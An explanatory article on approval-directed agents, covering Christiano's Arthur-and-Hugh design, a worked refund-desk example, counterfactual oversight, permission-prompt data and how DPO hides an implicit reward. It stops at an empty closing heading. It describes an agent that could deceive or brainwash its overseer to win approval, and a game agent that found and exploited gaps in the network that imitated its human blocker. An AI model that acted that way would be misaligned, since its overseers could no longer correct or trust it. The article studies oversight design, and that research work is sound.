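# Approval-directed agents and whether they must predict their overseer

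## What is an approval-directed agent?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that picks each action by estimating how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate that action after careful thought. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in *Approval directed agents* (2014) as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about some desired state of the world. He worried that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and have a motive to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it.

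Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, and *R(s, a)* is Hugh's considered rating of that action in that situation, from 0 to 1. The expectation averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what that rating would be.

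That average makes the choice of rating scale important. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best choice 1 and the other choice 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that fails and only a small penalty for needless caution. For example, Hugh could rate a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge would hold. Driving would still have an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur would stay put because that rates higher.

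### Goal-directed and approval-directed choice

A goal-directed agent follows a rule of the same shape with a different quantity inside it:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome}) \mid s, a]$$

*U* scores how the world turns out. Christiano uses chess to illustrate the difference between the two rules. An optimal goal-directed player makes good moves, even if no one watching can see why they are good, while Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would rate highly. They usually choose the same move. But if giving up the queen would force a win in thirty moves, and Hugh would still call it a blunder after hours of study, the goal-directed player would give up the queen and Arthur wouldn't.

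Consequences affect Arthur's choices only through Hugh, who should rate an action higher when he expects it to turn out better. Caspar Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that Christiano never defined the agent formally but still treats it as crucial that the overseer looks at the action and does not observe its results.

The same condition appears in a recent training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite Christiano's essay as setting out a similar target and turn it into an objective for reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by rewarding what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA deletes that sum and puts the overseer's judgment in its place:

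$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \; \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing the result. If the immediate reward is included in Hugh's rating or set to zero, this is Christiano's rule.

An agent can also pursue approval in a different way, by doing whatever gets it a high score. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* takes this distinction from the researcher Abram Demski. A system that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. But if the present, unbrainwashed Hugh evaluates the plan "brainwash Hugh", he generally rates it low and the agent drops it. Oesterheld defines an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximize the score it receives, which is loose enough to cover both kinds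 of agent. Christiano's definition covers only agents whose plans are evaluated by the present Hugh.

### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano accepts that this design limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two sets the limit. For example, if Arthur is brilliant at chess but Hugh is mediocre, Arthur plays mediocre chess. In the limiting case, where Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, Arthur is in effect following Hugh's instructions.

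Farquhar and colleagues discuss a real example, the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained on human foresight would struggle to find such a move, if it found it at all. In Go, missing the move is purely a loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the measure of success is flawed, a move that people can't understand may be a discovery or may exploit the flaw, and human observers can't be counted on to tell which.

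An assistant no better than Hugh could still be useful to him, partly because the "Hugh" in the formula is much more able than the real one. He takes part only in a hypothetical rating process, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and he can (hypothetically) spend far longer on each decision than would be practical, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. Christiano expects that billions of small, well-judged choices can add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. Recognizing a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, as Farquhar and colleagues note, so Hugh only needs to be good at judging.

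The minimum rule is therefore a looser bound than it sounds, and it is an informal claim with no proof. Most of what loosens it depends on ratings that Hugh never gives, so something else has to supply them.

### Ratings on reflection

In his 2014 essay, Christiano suggests that "at length" should mean a few hours. He prefers this to a very long time because a person who reflects for long enough may change his priorities or convince himself that he lives in a simulation, while a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is close to ordinary life.

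AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, illustrates what reflection adds. In *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, AlphaZero's quick preference is the move its trained network outputs immediately, while its preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search through possible continuations. Both preferences concern the next move.

Christiano's follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, explains why a modest amount of reflection might be enough. To rate an entire future properly, Hugh would have to learn more than humanity yet knows and decide what kind of society he wants, because that future may span billions of years and include societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To rate an action, he only needs to know what the agent knows.

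He illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, Hugh could work out which one. Suppose the agent considers its evidence for as long as it can and concludes that the diamond is, say, 70% likely to be in A. A Hugh who has the same evidence and thinks at least as long will also favour A, so an agent that predicts his rating picks A, as would an agent that tried to find the diamond. Predicting a wiser Hugh who had worked out the true location wouldn't improve the choice, because the agent would still think he was 70% likely to answer A.

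The argument depends heavily on Hugh knowing everything the agent knows. Oesterheld assumes this in his formal model. Christiano leaves open whether people with AI assistants could come to understand everything their systems understand, and calls this a key question. If they can't, the agent may have evidence about the boxes that the rating doesn't take into account.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano defines a stricter notion. A person spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle *J* about any related question along the way. *R<sup>J</sup>* denotes the answers the person gives with that help. *J* reflects the person's considered judgment if *J* = *R<sup>J</sup>*, meaning that further reflection changes nothing. A standard theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, but its answers may be bad. For example, an answer that caused everyone who read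 it to repeat it would also meet the condition. For most purposes the weaker sense, the score Hugh would give after thinking properly, is enough.

Even the weaker sense differs from how people approve things in practice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts from an agent start to click approve by reflex. A system built on those clicks as ratings would be directed by Hugh's reflexes. Christiano expects a careless Hugh to produce a lackadaisical agent rather than a hostile one, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't make the agent useful.

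In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans tried to measure the gap between quick and slow judgments in a pilot study with paid online participants. In one task, participants had between 5 and 320 seconds to judge whether a quantity, such as the weight of a bushpig, was below a given number. Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest. In the other task, they had between 20 and 540 seconds and a restricted search engine to judge whether a politician's statement was true, and accuracy rose less, from 56% to 65%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% on the first task and 52% on the second, so the quick judgments carried a little information.

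However, participants also grew more confident with more time. On the political statements, their confidence exceeded their accuracy, so squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes, tended to increase. The questions also had factual answers to check against, which Hugh's view of a refund does not.

### Where the ratings come from

The formula doesn't specify what supplies *R*. Hugh is the obvious source, but also the one whose capacity runs out first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can no longer approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions, so human review has to concentrate on selected points. Three substitutes for Hugh could supply *R* between those points.

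- A **predictor** is a learned model that estimates Hugh's considered rating of an action he has not rated. This is the usual design.
- A **fixed rating oracle** is a source of ratings that does not change while the agent runs, such as a table, a set of rules, a checking program or a frozen model.
- An **approval log** is a stored record of situations, the actions taken in them and the ratings Hugh gave.

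These designs overlap. Engineers usually train a predictor on an approval log, and if they freeze it before deployment, it becomes a fixed rating oracle that still contains a model of Hugh. So it matters what a given oracle contains and what a given agent does with its log.

There are two reasons to consider dropping the predictor. Its ratings can differ from the ones Hugh would actually give, and an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find actions where they differ. A predictor good enough to avoid this is also a detailed model of a human, which some researchers consider a hazard in itself.

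The question is whether an agent can be approval-directed without predicting its overseer. If a fixed rating oracle or an approval log can replace the predictor, we must also ask what the agent can no longer do and how much safer the replacement makes it.

### The refund desk

For example, Arthur might handle 10,000 refund requests a day for an online shop. For each request, it can refund the customer, refuse, offer store credit or ask Hugh. Asking Hugh is an action with its own rating, like the others, as in Christiano's essay, where Hugh can approve of the decision to consult him.

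Hugh needs five minutes for a considered rating, to read the messages, look up the courier's record and think about what the shop owes the customer. This is shorter than Christiano's few hours, but much longer than a reflexive click takes.

For example, a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. Arthur cannot tell whether it broke in transit or afterwards, but Hugh would find out from the courier's record. The table gives invented ratings for each case and the expected rating at two levels of confidence that the lamp broke in transit.

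| Action | Rating if it broke in transit | Rating if it broke afterwards | Expected rating at 60% | Expected rating at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Offer credit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.585 |
| Ask Hugh | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Arthur asks Hugh at 60% confidence and pays the refund at 95%. It switches at 75%, where the expected rating of a refund, 0.1 + 0.8*p*, reaches 0.7.

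Every number in the two middle columns is a rating that somebody or something has to provide. Rating four actions for each of 10,000 requests a day takes 40,000 ratings. Hugh can give 96 a day if he works eight hours without a break.

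## Why does acting on approval seem to require predicting it?

Hugh can supply 96 of the 40,000 ratings that the refund desk needs each day. The argument that Arthur has to predict the rest has three steps:

1. Arthur needs the ratings before it acts, because it uses them to choose.
2. Arthur needs a rating for every action it could take, including the ones it will reject.
3. Each rating is the result of minutes or hours of thought that Hugh has not done.

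If all three hold, Arthur has to choose by ratings that don't exist yet, so it has to estimate them. But a live human could meet some of these demands, though with drawbacks worth examining.

### Rating an action before it happens

Hugh can rate an action before the agent takes it, as long as the environment pauses while he does. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried a version of this with programs learning to play three Atari video games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as the player's character dying on the first level of Road Runner.

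Nobody could keep this up for a training run of 100 million time steps. At one second per step, it would take nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. So Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions and used it in the person's place. In Pong and Space Invaders, the network blocked every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

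The overseer's job was also easy. Saunders and colleagues picked catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice one coming and needed no skill at the game. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund takes more thought.

When people have to approve harder things quickly, they can miss dangerous ones, as recent data on coding agents shows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into allowed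 and blocked, stopped 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the exact gap may not carry over to other settings. People also pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Still, a live human who has to approve every action in advance mostly gives quick reactions, whereas Arthur's rule calls for considered ratings.

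### Rating the actions Arthur rejects

A permission prompt concerns one action that the agent has already picked. Arthur's rule compares all the available actions, so Arthur needs ratings for all of them to find the best one. In the lamp example, Hugh might well allow a refund with an expected rating of 0.58 if it were the only action he saw. He would discover that asking him was better, at 0.70, only by rating that action too.

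At five minutes per rating, the refund desk's 10,000 daily requests cost the following.

| What Hugh rates | Ratings a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All four options for every request | 40,000 | 3,333 |
| The chosen action for every request | 10,000 | 833 |
| The chosen action in 1% of requests | 100 | 8.3 |

Rating everything would take 417 people working eight hours a day. Once Hugh has read the courier's record, he could probably rate all four options together, but that would still take 833 hours, or 104 people, and those people could decide the refunds themselves. Reviewing 1% of requests would take one person slightly more than a working day, but Arthur would then have to handle the other 99% without any rating from Hugh.

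If Arthur writes its own replies to customers, it also has far more than four options, because there are more possible messages than anyone could list.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes counts the evaluations that take place while an agent is still thinking. He says a person going about an ordinary day considers multiple plans per second, or millions a year. He expects that AI systems doing enough work to matter would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Even one plan per second, for 16 hours a day, adds up to 21 million a year. If an overseer spent five minutes on each, a single agent would keep almost 900 overseers busy full-time.

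Hiring more people might not help either, because the agent's plans would refer to its own internal picture of the world, which people might not be able to read. Byrnes concludes that "some learned substitute" has to take the human's place. He doesn't claim to know how to build a good one, or what happens when its ratings differ from the human's.

He does have an everyday example of a substitute at work. Someone who takes pride in being honest may judge a plan by imagining what an admired friend would think of it. The friend doesn't have to be present, and the imagined verdict arrives immediately, however many plans the person considers. (Byrnes is mainly interested in what this example implies about manipulation.)

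His count depends on the agent evaluating candidate plans one by one as it runs. A policy already trained on a modest number of scores might produce an action without doing this. The count also rules out a live human evaluator, but it doesn't show that the substitute has to be a model of a human, since a computer can also apply a rulebook a trillion times.

### Deliberation that nobody has done

The third step is harder to do with a rulebook. Hugh's considered rating of a new request is the rating he would give after looking into it, and nobody has done that yet. Hugh only has time to look into a few requests, so his considered ratings of the rest are hypothetical.

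Christiano makes generous use of this. In *Approval directed agents*, the resources he allows the hypothetical Hugh include the benefit of hindsight. No live overseer could give a rating with hindsight before the action, however much anyone paid him. (It also fits badly with the condition, which Oesterheld treats as crucial, that the overseer doesn't observe the results.)

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives up some of this freedom. He prefers to train the agent by supervised learning, that is, from labelled examples. The labels are the answers that the deliberation produces, so somebody has to actually carry it out. He therefore expects to settle for fairly short deliberation, such as a week of work by people and existing AI systems, though even that would make the labels expensive.

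Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether a machine can predict the result of deliberation from so few examples in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, on the same two kinds of question as Evans's pilot study. Participants gave a quick probability that a statement was true and could then revise it twice. They had about four minutes in total for each estimation question and about eight for each political statement. The algorithms had to predict the final, slow answers.

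| Predictor | Mean squared error, political statements | Mean squared error, estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm with 97% of slow answers hidden in training | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Knows the truth and assumes people give it with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

Lower is better, so the best algorithm beat constant guessing by a modest margin. More surprisingly, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the facts (last row) did much worse than constant guessing, because people hedge and make mistakes. Knowing the right answer to a question is therefore a different skill from predicting what a person will say about it, and Arthur's rule requires the second skill.

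The row with the hidden answers suggests that, at the refund desk, Hugh could give many quick ratings and a few slow ones, and a predictor could learn the slow ones from the mixture. However, Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations. One is that the quick and slow answers were too similar, which makes one easy to predict from the other.

The best algorithm on most of these tests also pooled other people's answers to the same question, so it would have no data for a question that nobody had answered, and every refund request is such a question. Evans and colleagues tried language models, but found them difficult to train on so little data. Language models have improved a lot since 2018, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a predictor could do now.

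### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a design that needs very little of the overseer's time. With a human "in the loop", a system does what a person tells it to do. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can override it. Neither arrangement suits a desk that receives a request every nine seconds. Christiano's alternative works as follows:

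1. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends a person the relevant context and asks for a judgment. The person can take hours and may answer long after the system has acted.
3. If the coin comes up tails, the system asks nobody.
4. In both cases, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses the prediction in making its decision.

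So even when the system does consult someone, it acts on the prediction. The person's answer serves as a real result for the predictor to predict, and as data from which it can learn. This works only if the system can't foresee the coin. (The random choice of cases also supports a guarantee about how the predictor behaves on the rest.)

The design meets all three demands by putting a model of the overseer in charge. The model can predict the overseer's judgment of any option before the agent acts, even if the overseer never deliberates about that option. Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes such a model as a "human imitation" that oversees a larger AI system.

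In a grant's project summary, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, Christiano writes that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable. With a 0.001% coin, the refund desk would consult Hugh once every ten days, or about 37 times a year. With a 1% coin, it would consult him 100 times a day, which would take him the 8.3 hours shown in the table if he rates one action each time.

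He acknowledges that the design needs "an algorithm that can effectively predict human judgments", and he sees no guarantee that such algorithms will be good enough for the systems they help to oversee. But he is confident that they will be by the time AI reaches roughly human level, because predicting a person never requires superhuman ability. That is plausible for Hugh at his desk with a courier's record, but harder to accept if Hugh has a week to think and a staff of AI assistants, since no human could immediately predict what that group would conclude.

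Christiano gives two reasons why the probability of consultation can't fall to zero. One is that an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what he is supposed to do. This is a weak constraint because it applies to the overseer's total workload, not to each machine. An overseer of thousands of machines could stay in practice by carefully reviewing a few of their decisions a day.

The other reason is training data. A sophisticated system could learn a lot about its overseer from other evidence. If it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the speaker will object to a plan that drops them, even if it has no examples of dropped boxes. A weak system may have to consult the overseer regularly, although many similar systems can share the answers. A thousand refund desks, each with a 0.001% chance of consulting the overseer on any given decision, would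 together collect 100 consultations a day.

Even these reasons aren't absolute. Christiano allows that a predictor able to handle more extreme hypotheticals might need no overseer at all. Such a predictor could work out what an untrained Bob would say if someone had trained him for the job. So how often Hugh has to answer depends on how much information the predictor already has about people.

Christiano also suggests testing whether a predictor is good enough for a given task by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether the AI or a human better predicts their conclusions. At the refund desk, Hugh could compare his own ten-second guesses and Arthur's predictions with his five-minute ratings. If Arthur's predictions were closer, using them in place of Hugh's quick approvals would be an improvement. Anthropic tested its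 classifier in a similar way, but scored both sides on whether they stopped a planted command, which is easier to define than a considered rating.

### Learning approval from examples

The coin determines when Hugh gives an answer. Christiano's 2014 essay also sketches how Arthur could turn answers into choices, depending on what kind of AI is available. In the easy case, a system can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary English. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 after a few hours' thought, and has Arthur take the action with the highest expected rating.

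In a harder case, the programmer only has a program that learns a function from labelled examples. Christiano writes approval[*T*](*a*) for the rating that belongs to action *a* at time step *T*. Arthur maintains a probabilistic model of two sequences, its observations and these approval values, and chooses

$$a_T = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{approval}[T](a) \mid \text{observations and ratings so far}\right]$$

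Arthur then acts, moves on to step *T* + 1 and records what it observes. At any point Hugh may enter a value for any action at any step, and Arthur updates its model.

Suppose that Arthur pays a refund on request 4,117, and three days later Hugh discovers that the customer broke the lamp. Hugh can then enter an approval rating of 0.1 for paying the refund and 0.9 for refusing it, even though Arthur didn't refuse. Hugh will never rate most actions, so for most of them Arthur is predicting the rating Hugh would give.

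Christiano is less comfortable with this version than with the one that uses English, and he wouldn't want to use it where the stakes are high. One problem is that Hugh enters the ratings later, and they depend partly on what Arthur does now. To predict them, Arthur therefore has to make predictions about itself.

Another weakness is that someone other than Hugh might be able to enter ratings. If Arthur expects a fraudster to get hold of the keyboard next week and approve every refund, those expected ratings could affect its choices today. An agent that waited for real ratings would avoid this problem but wouldn't get much done.

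### Why a single best guess is not enough

The formula averages over Hugh's possible ratings, so the predictor has to account for the unlikely ones too. In the bridge example, the most likely rating for driving is a 1, because the bridge will probably hold. If the predictor reports only that rating, Arthur drives across, even if Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes.

The broken lamp is another example. If the agent is 60% confident that the lamp broke in transit, the most likely rating for a refund is 0.9. An agent that uses the most likely rating therefore gives the refund, even though asking Hugh has a higher expected rating. So the predictor has to represent its uncertainty about Hugh's answer.

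*Approval directed agents* proposes a second remedy besides ratings that reflect the stakes. Hugh gives driving a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, even when Hugh himself knows that it will hold. Arthur then has to predict what Hugh thinks of taking a 1% risk, which is probably easier than predicting what Hugh knows about the bridge. But this works only if Hugh can find out what Arthur knew at the time. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies.

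### Is approval too hard to predict?

An approval-directed agent might fail to work out what its overseer approves of. Christiano doubts that this is a serious problem. He expects sophisticated AI to be good at predicting people, and an AI that couldn't do it would probably also be worse than humans at acting in the world. Even a fairly weak system could learn that its overseer tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

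He concedes that data is a difficulty, since there is far more data about what leads to what than about what a given user approves of. But predicting approval can be easy in narrow tasks. He describes a function he wrote that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. The rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also have determined when to prompt him for more labels.

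Christiano expects a simple misunderstanding to make the agent inert rather than malicious. For deeper misunderstandings, Hugh can approve of Arthur's decision to consult him. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that simple misunderstandings make an agent inert. Their Road Runner agent found situations in which the network that imitated the human failed to block it, which led to more deaths. That agent was pursuing a high game score, which gave it a reason to end up in such situations. Arthur may not have that reason, but the experiment still shows that errors in a predictor don't always make a system do less.

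The second part works only if Arthur realizes that it is unsure. If it is 95% confident that the lamp broke in transit when the evidence supports only 60%, it will pay the refund because it expects a rating of 0.86. The proper estimate is 0.58, and asking would have scored 0.70.

Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to sometimes require a consultation in high-stakes settings even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur also asks when it wrongly thinks it knows. For example, Hugh could rate asking at 0.95 for any item worth more than $500. No other action can score above 0.9, so Arthur would ask every time, no matter how confident it was. Hugh only has time for this if such requests are rare.

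## Can an agent learn from approval without a model of the overseer?

Arthur needs ratings in advance only because it compares its options before it acts. A trained policy, usually a neural network that maps a situation directly to an action, doesn't have to compare options. Hugh scores some of the actions it takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. When a new refund request arrives, the policy produces an action, and nothing in the system outputs a rating.

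Such a system has no explicit predictor, meaning a separate component that engineers could inspect, replace or delete. But the policy may still be an implicit predictor, with information about Hugh's ratings spread through its network.

### Two learners and a rare review

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system without an explicit predictor. It uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and follows these steps whenever it has to act:

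1. A proposes an action.
2. With 99% probability, the system takes the action and nobody reviews it.
3. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action, B gets a payoff of 0 and A gets no score.
4. If B challenges, a human operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
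5. After a challenge, the system drops the proposal and A makes a new one.

While scoring, the operator can consult more agents of the same kind, in which B can challenge every proposal. Christiano considers this help critical because the operator may be unable to find a proposal's faults alone.

At the refund desk, B would see about 100 of the 10,000 daily requests. If B challenged ten of them, Hugh would spend around 50 minutes a day on reviews. A proposes each action as if someone would score it, but it doesn't have to calculate the score first. In Christiano's coin-flip design, the system has to predict Hugh's answer every time.

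B's payoffs do make it close to a predictor. If *p* is the probability that Hugh will find a challenge appropriate, challenging earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, while staying silent earns 0. B therefore does best by challenging whenever *p* is above one half, which makes its output a one-bit forecast of Hugh's verdict. Christiano's summary of the proposal leaves B out and sends a small random share of actions to the operator. At the refund desk, that would mean 100 reviews a day instead of ten. Random review would also remove a weakness of relying on B, since A never gets a score for a bad habit that B fails to challenge.

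Christiano says programmers could write this code today, although existing learning algorithms would perform badly as A and B. He doesn't expect state-of-the-art performance in most domains, partly because A has to explain its proposals well enough for the operator to judge them. Training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor command was right.

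### How a score changes a policy

Christiano takes the learning algorithm as given. A standard choice is the policy gradient, which shows why training needs no predictor. Let π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) be the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers θ takes action *a* in situation *s*. Its expected rating is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, R(s,a)$$

The training algorithm needs to know how *J* changes with θ. Hugh's rating of a given action doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

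$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \right]$$

The last expression is an average over actions that the policy takes. The algorithm can estimate it by letting the policy act, getting Hugh's rating of the action, and multiplying that rating by the gradient of the action's log-probability. It doesn't need ratings for actions the policy didn't take.

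Suppose the policy gives each of the four options for the broken lamp a probability of 25%, and it happens to pay the refund. Hugh finds that the lamp broke in transit and rates the refund 0.9. Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, say 0.5, so that only better-than-average ratings make an action more likely. With one adjustable number per option and a learning rate of 1, a single update raises the probability of a refund from 25% to 33% and lowers each of the others to 22%, although Hugh hasn't rated them.

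Repeated updates also account for Arthur's uncertainty. Among requests that look like this one, 60% of lamps broke in transit, so refunds get an average rating of 0.58, while asking Hugh always gets 0.70. Over many reviews, the policy shifts towards asking. Under his original rule, Arthur does this averaging before each decision, but here it happens during training.

Many training systems add a "critic", a network that predicts the average score and supplies the baseline. This explicit predictor is optional. A constant baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to one.

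A more serious limitation is that the policy gets no score for actions it never tries. If Arthur writes its own replies, a policy that starts with random strings of characters might never produce one that Hugh could approve, because almost all of them are nonsense. In practice, engineers start with a language model that has already learned to predict human writing. This model contains a lot of information about how people argue and judge before Hugh gives his first score. A system can therefore contain detailed models of people even if it has no predictor of Hugh.

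### Earlier agents of both kinds

Researchers have built agents with and without explicit predictors for years. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns a model of a human trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Its rule is close to Arthur's, but it uses the trainer's quick reactions instead of considered ratings.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no such model. It multiplies the trainer's feedback by the gradient of the log-probability of the action, as in the formula above. MacGlashan's group had found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving. For example, a trainer may stop praising a good action once the agent does it reliably. A model that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action could then stop rating the action as good. COACH instead treats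 feedback as a judgment of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour.

Methods for training language models divide in the same way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the policy directly on people's preferences, much like supervised learning, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

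| Design | Component that outputs ratings | How the agent picks an action |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's original rule | Yes, while acting | Highest predicted rating |
| TAMER | Yes, while acting | Highest predicted feedback |
| Reward modelling | Yes, during training | Runs the trained policy |
| A and B | None, though B forecasts verdicts | Runs A |
| COACH | None | Runs the trained policy |
| DPO | None | Runs the trained policy |

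### The reward inside a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, introduced DPO. The subtitle suggests that engineers who leave out the reward model end up with one anyway, and the paper's derivation shows how far that is true.

Preference training usually aims for a high reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for a response *y* to a prompt *x*, without moving the policy far from its starting point π<sub>ref</sub>:

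$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. With some algebra, the whole objective becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL term is never negative, so the best policy is π\* itself. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

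$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response therefore equals β times the log-ratio between the trained and starting policies, plus a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the remaining step, which is to substitute this into a model of how people choose between two responses. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels:

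$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts π to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The table applies this to the lamp at 60% confidence, with β = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each option 25%.

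| Action | Expected rating | Probability after training | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Hugh | 0.70 | 67.9% | 0.10 |
| Refund | 0.58 | 20.5% | −0.02 |
| Offer credit | 0.48 | 7.5% | −0.12 |
| Refuse | 0.42 | 4.1% | −0.18 |

Adding the constant, 0.60, to the last column gives Hugh's ratings. Someone who has only the two policies and β can work out that Hugh rates asking 0.12 higher than refunding, but not that he rates asking at 0.70.

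So a policy at the optimum of this objective does contain the differences between Hugh's ratings. But the log-ratio exists for any two policies that give every response some probability, regardless of how they were trained. If an engineer trains Arthur to follow a rulebook that refunds everything under $50, the log-ratio defines a reward for that too, even though it isn't based on any human's ratings. Testing is needed to find out whether the implicit reward matches Hugh's ratings on new requests. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward function.

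An implicit reward also contains much less information than a model of how Hugh thinks. The four numbers in the table represent what he prefers for this lamp, but not how he gets from the courier's record to a verdict.

Arthur's original rule would leave even less of a trace in its behaviour. Arthur would ask Hugh every time, so the other three options would have a probability of zero and a log-ratio of minus infinity. Its choices would show that asking ranks first, but not by how much. The KL penalty makes the policy store the gaps, and engineers choose whether to use that penalty.

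### The world-model theorem

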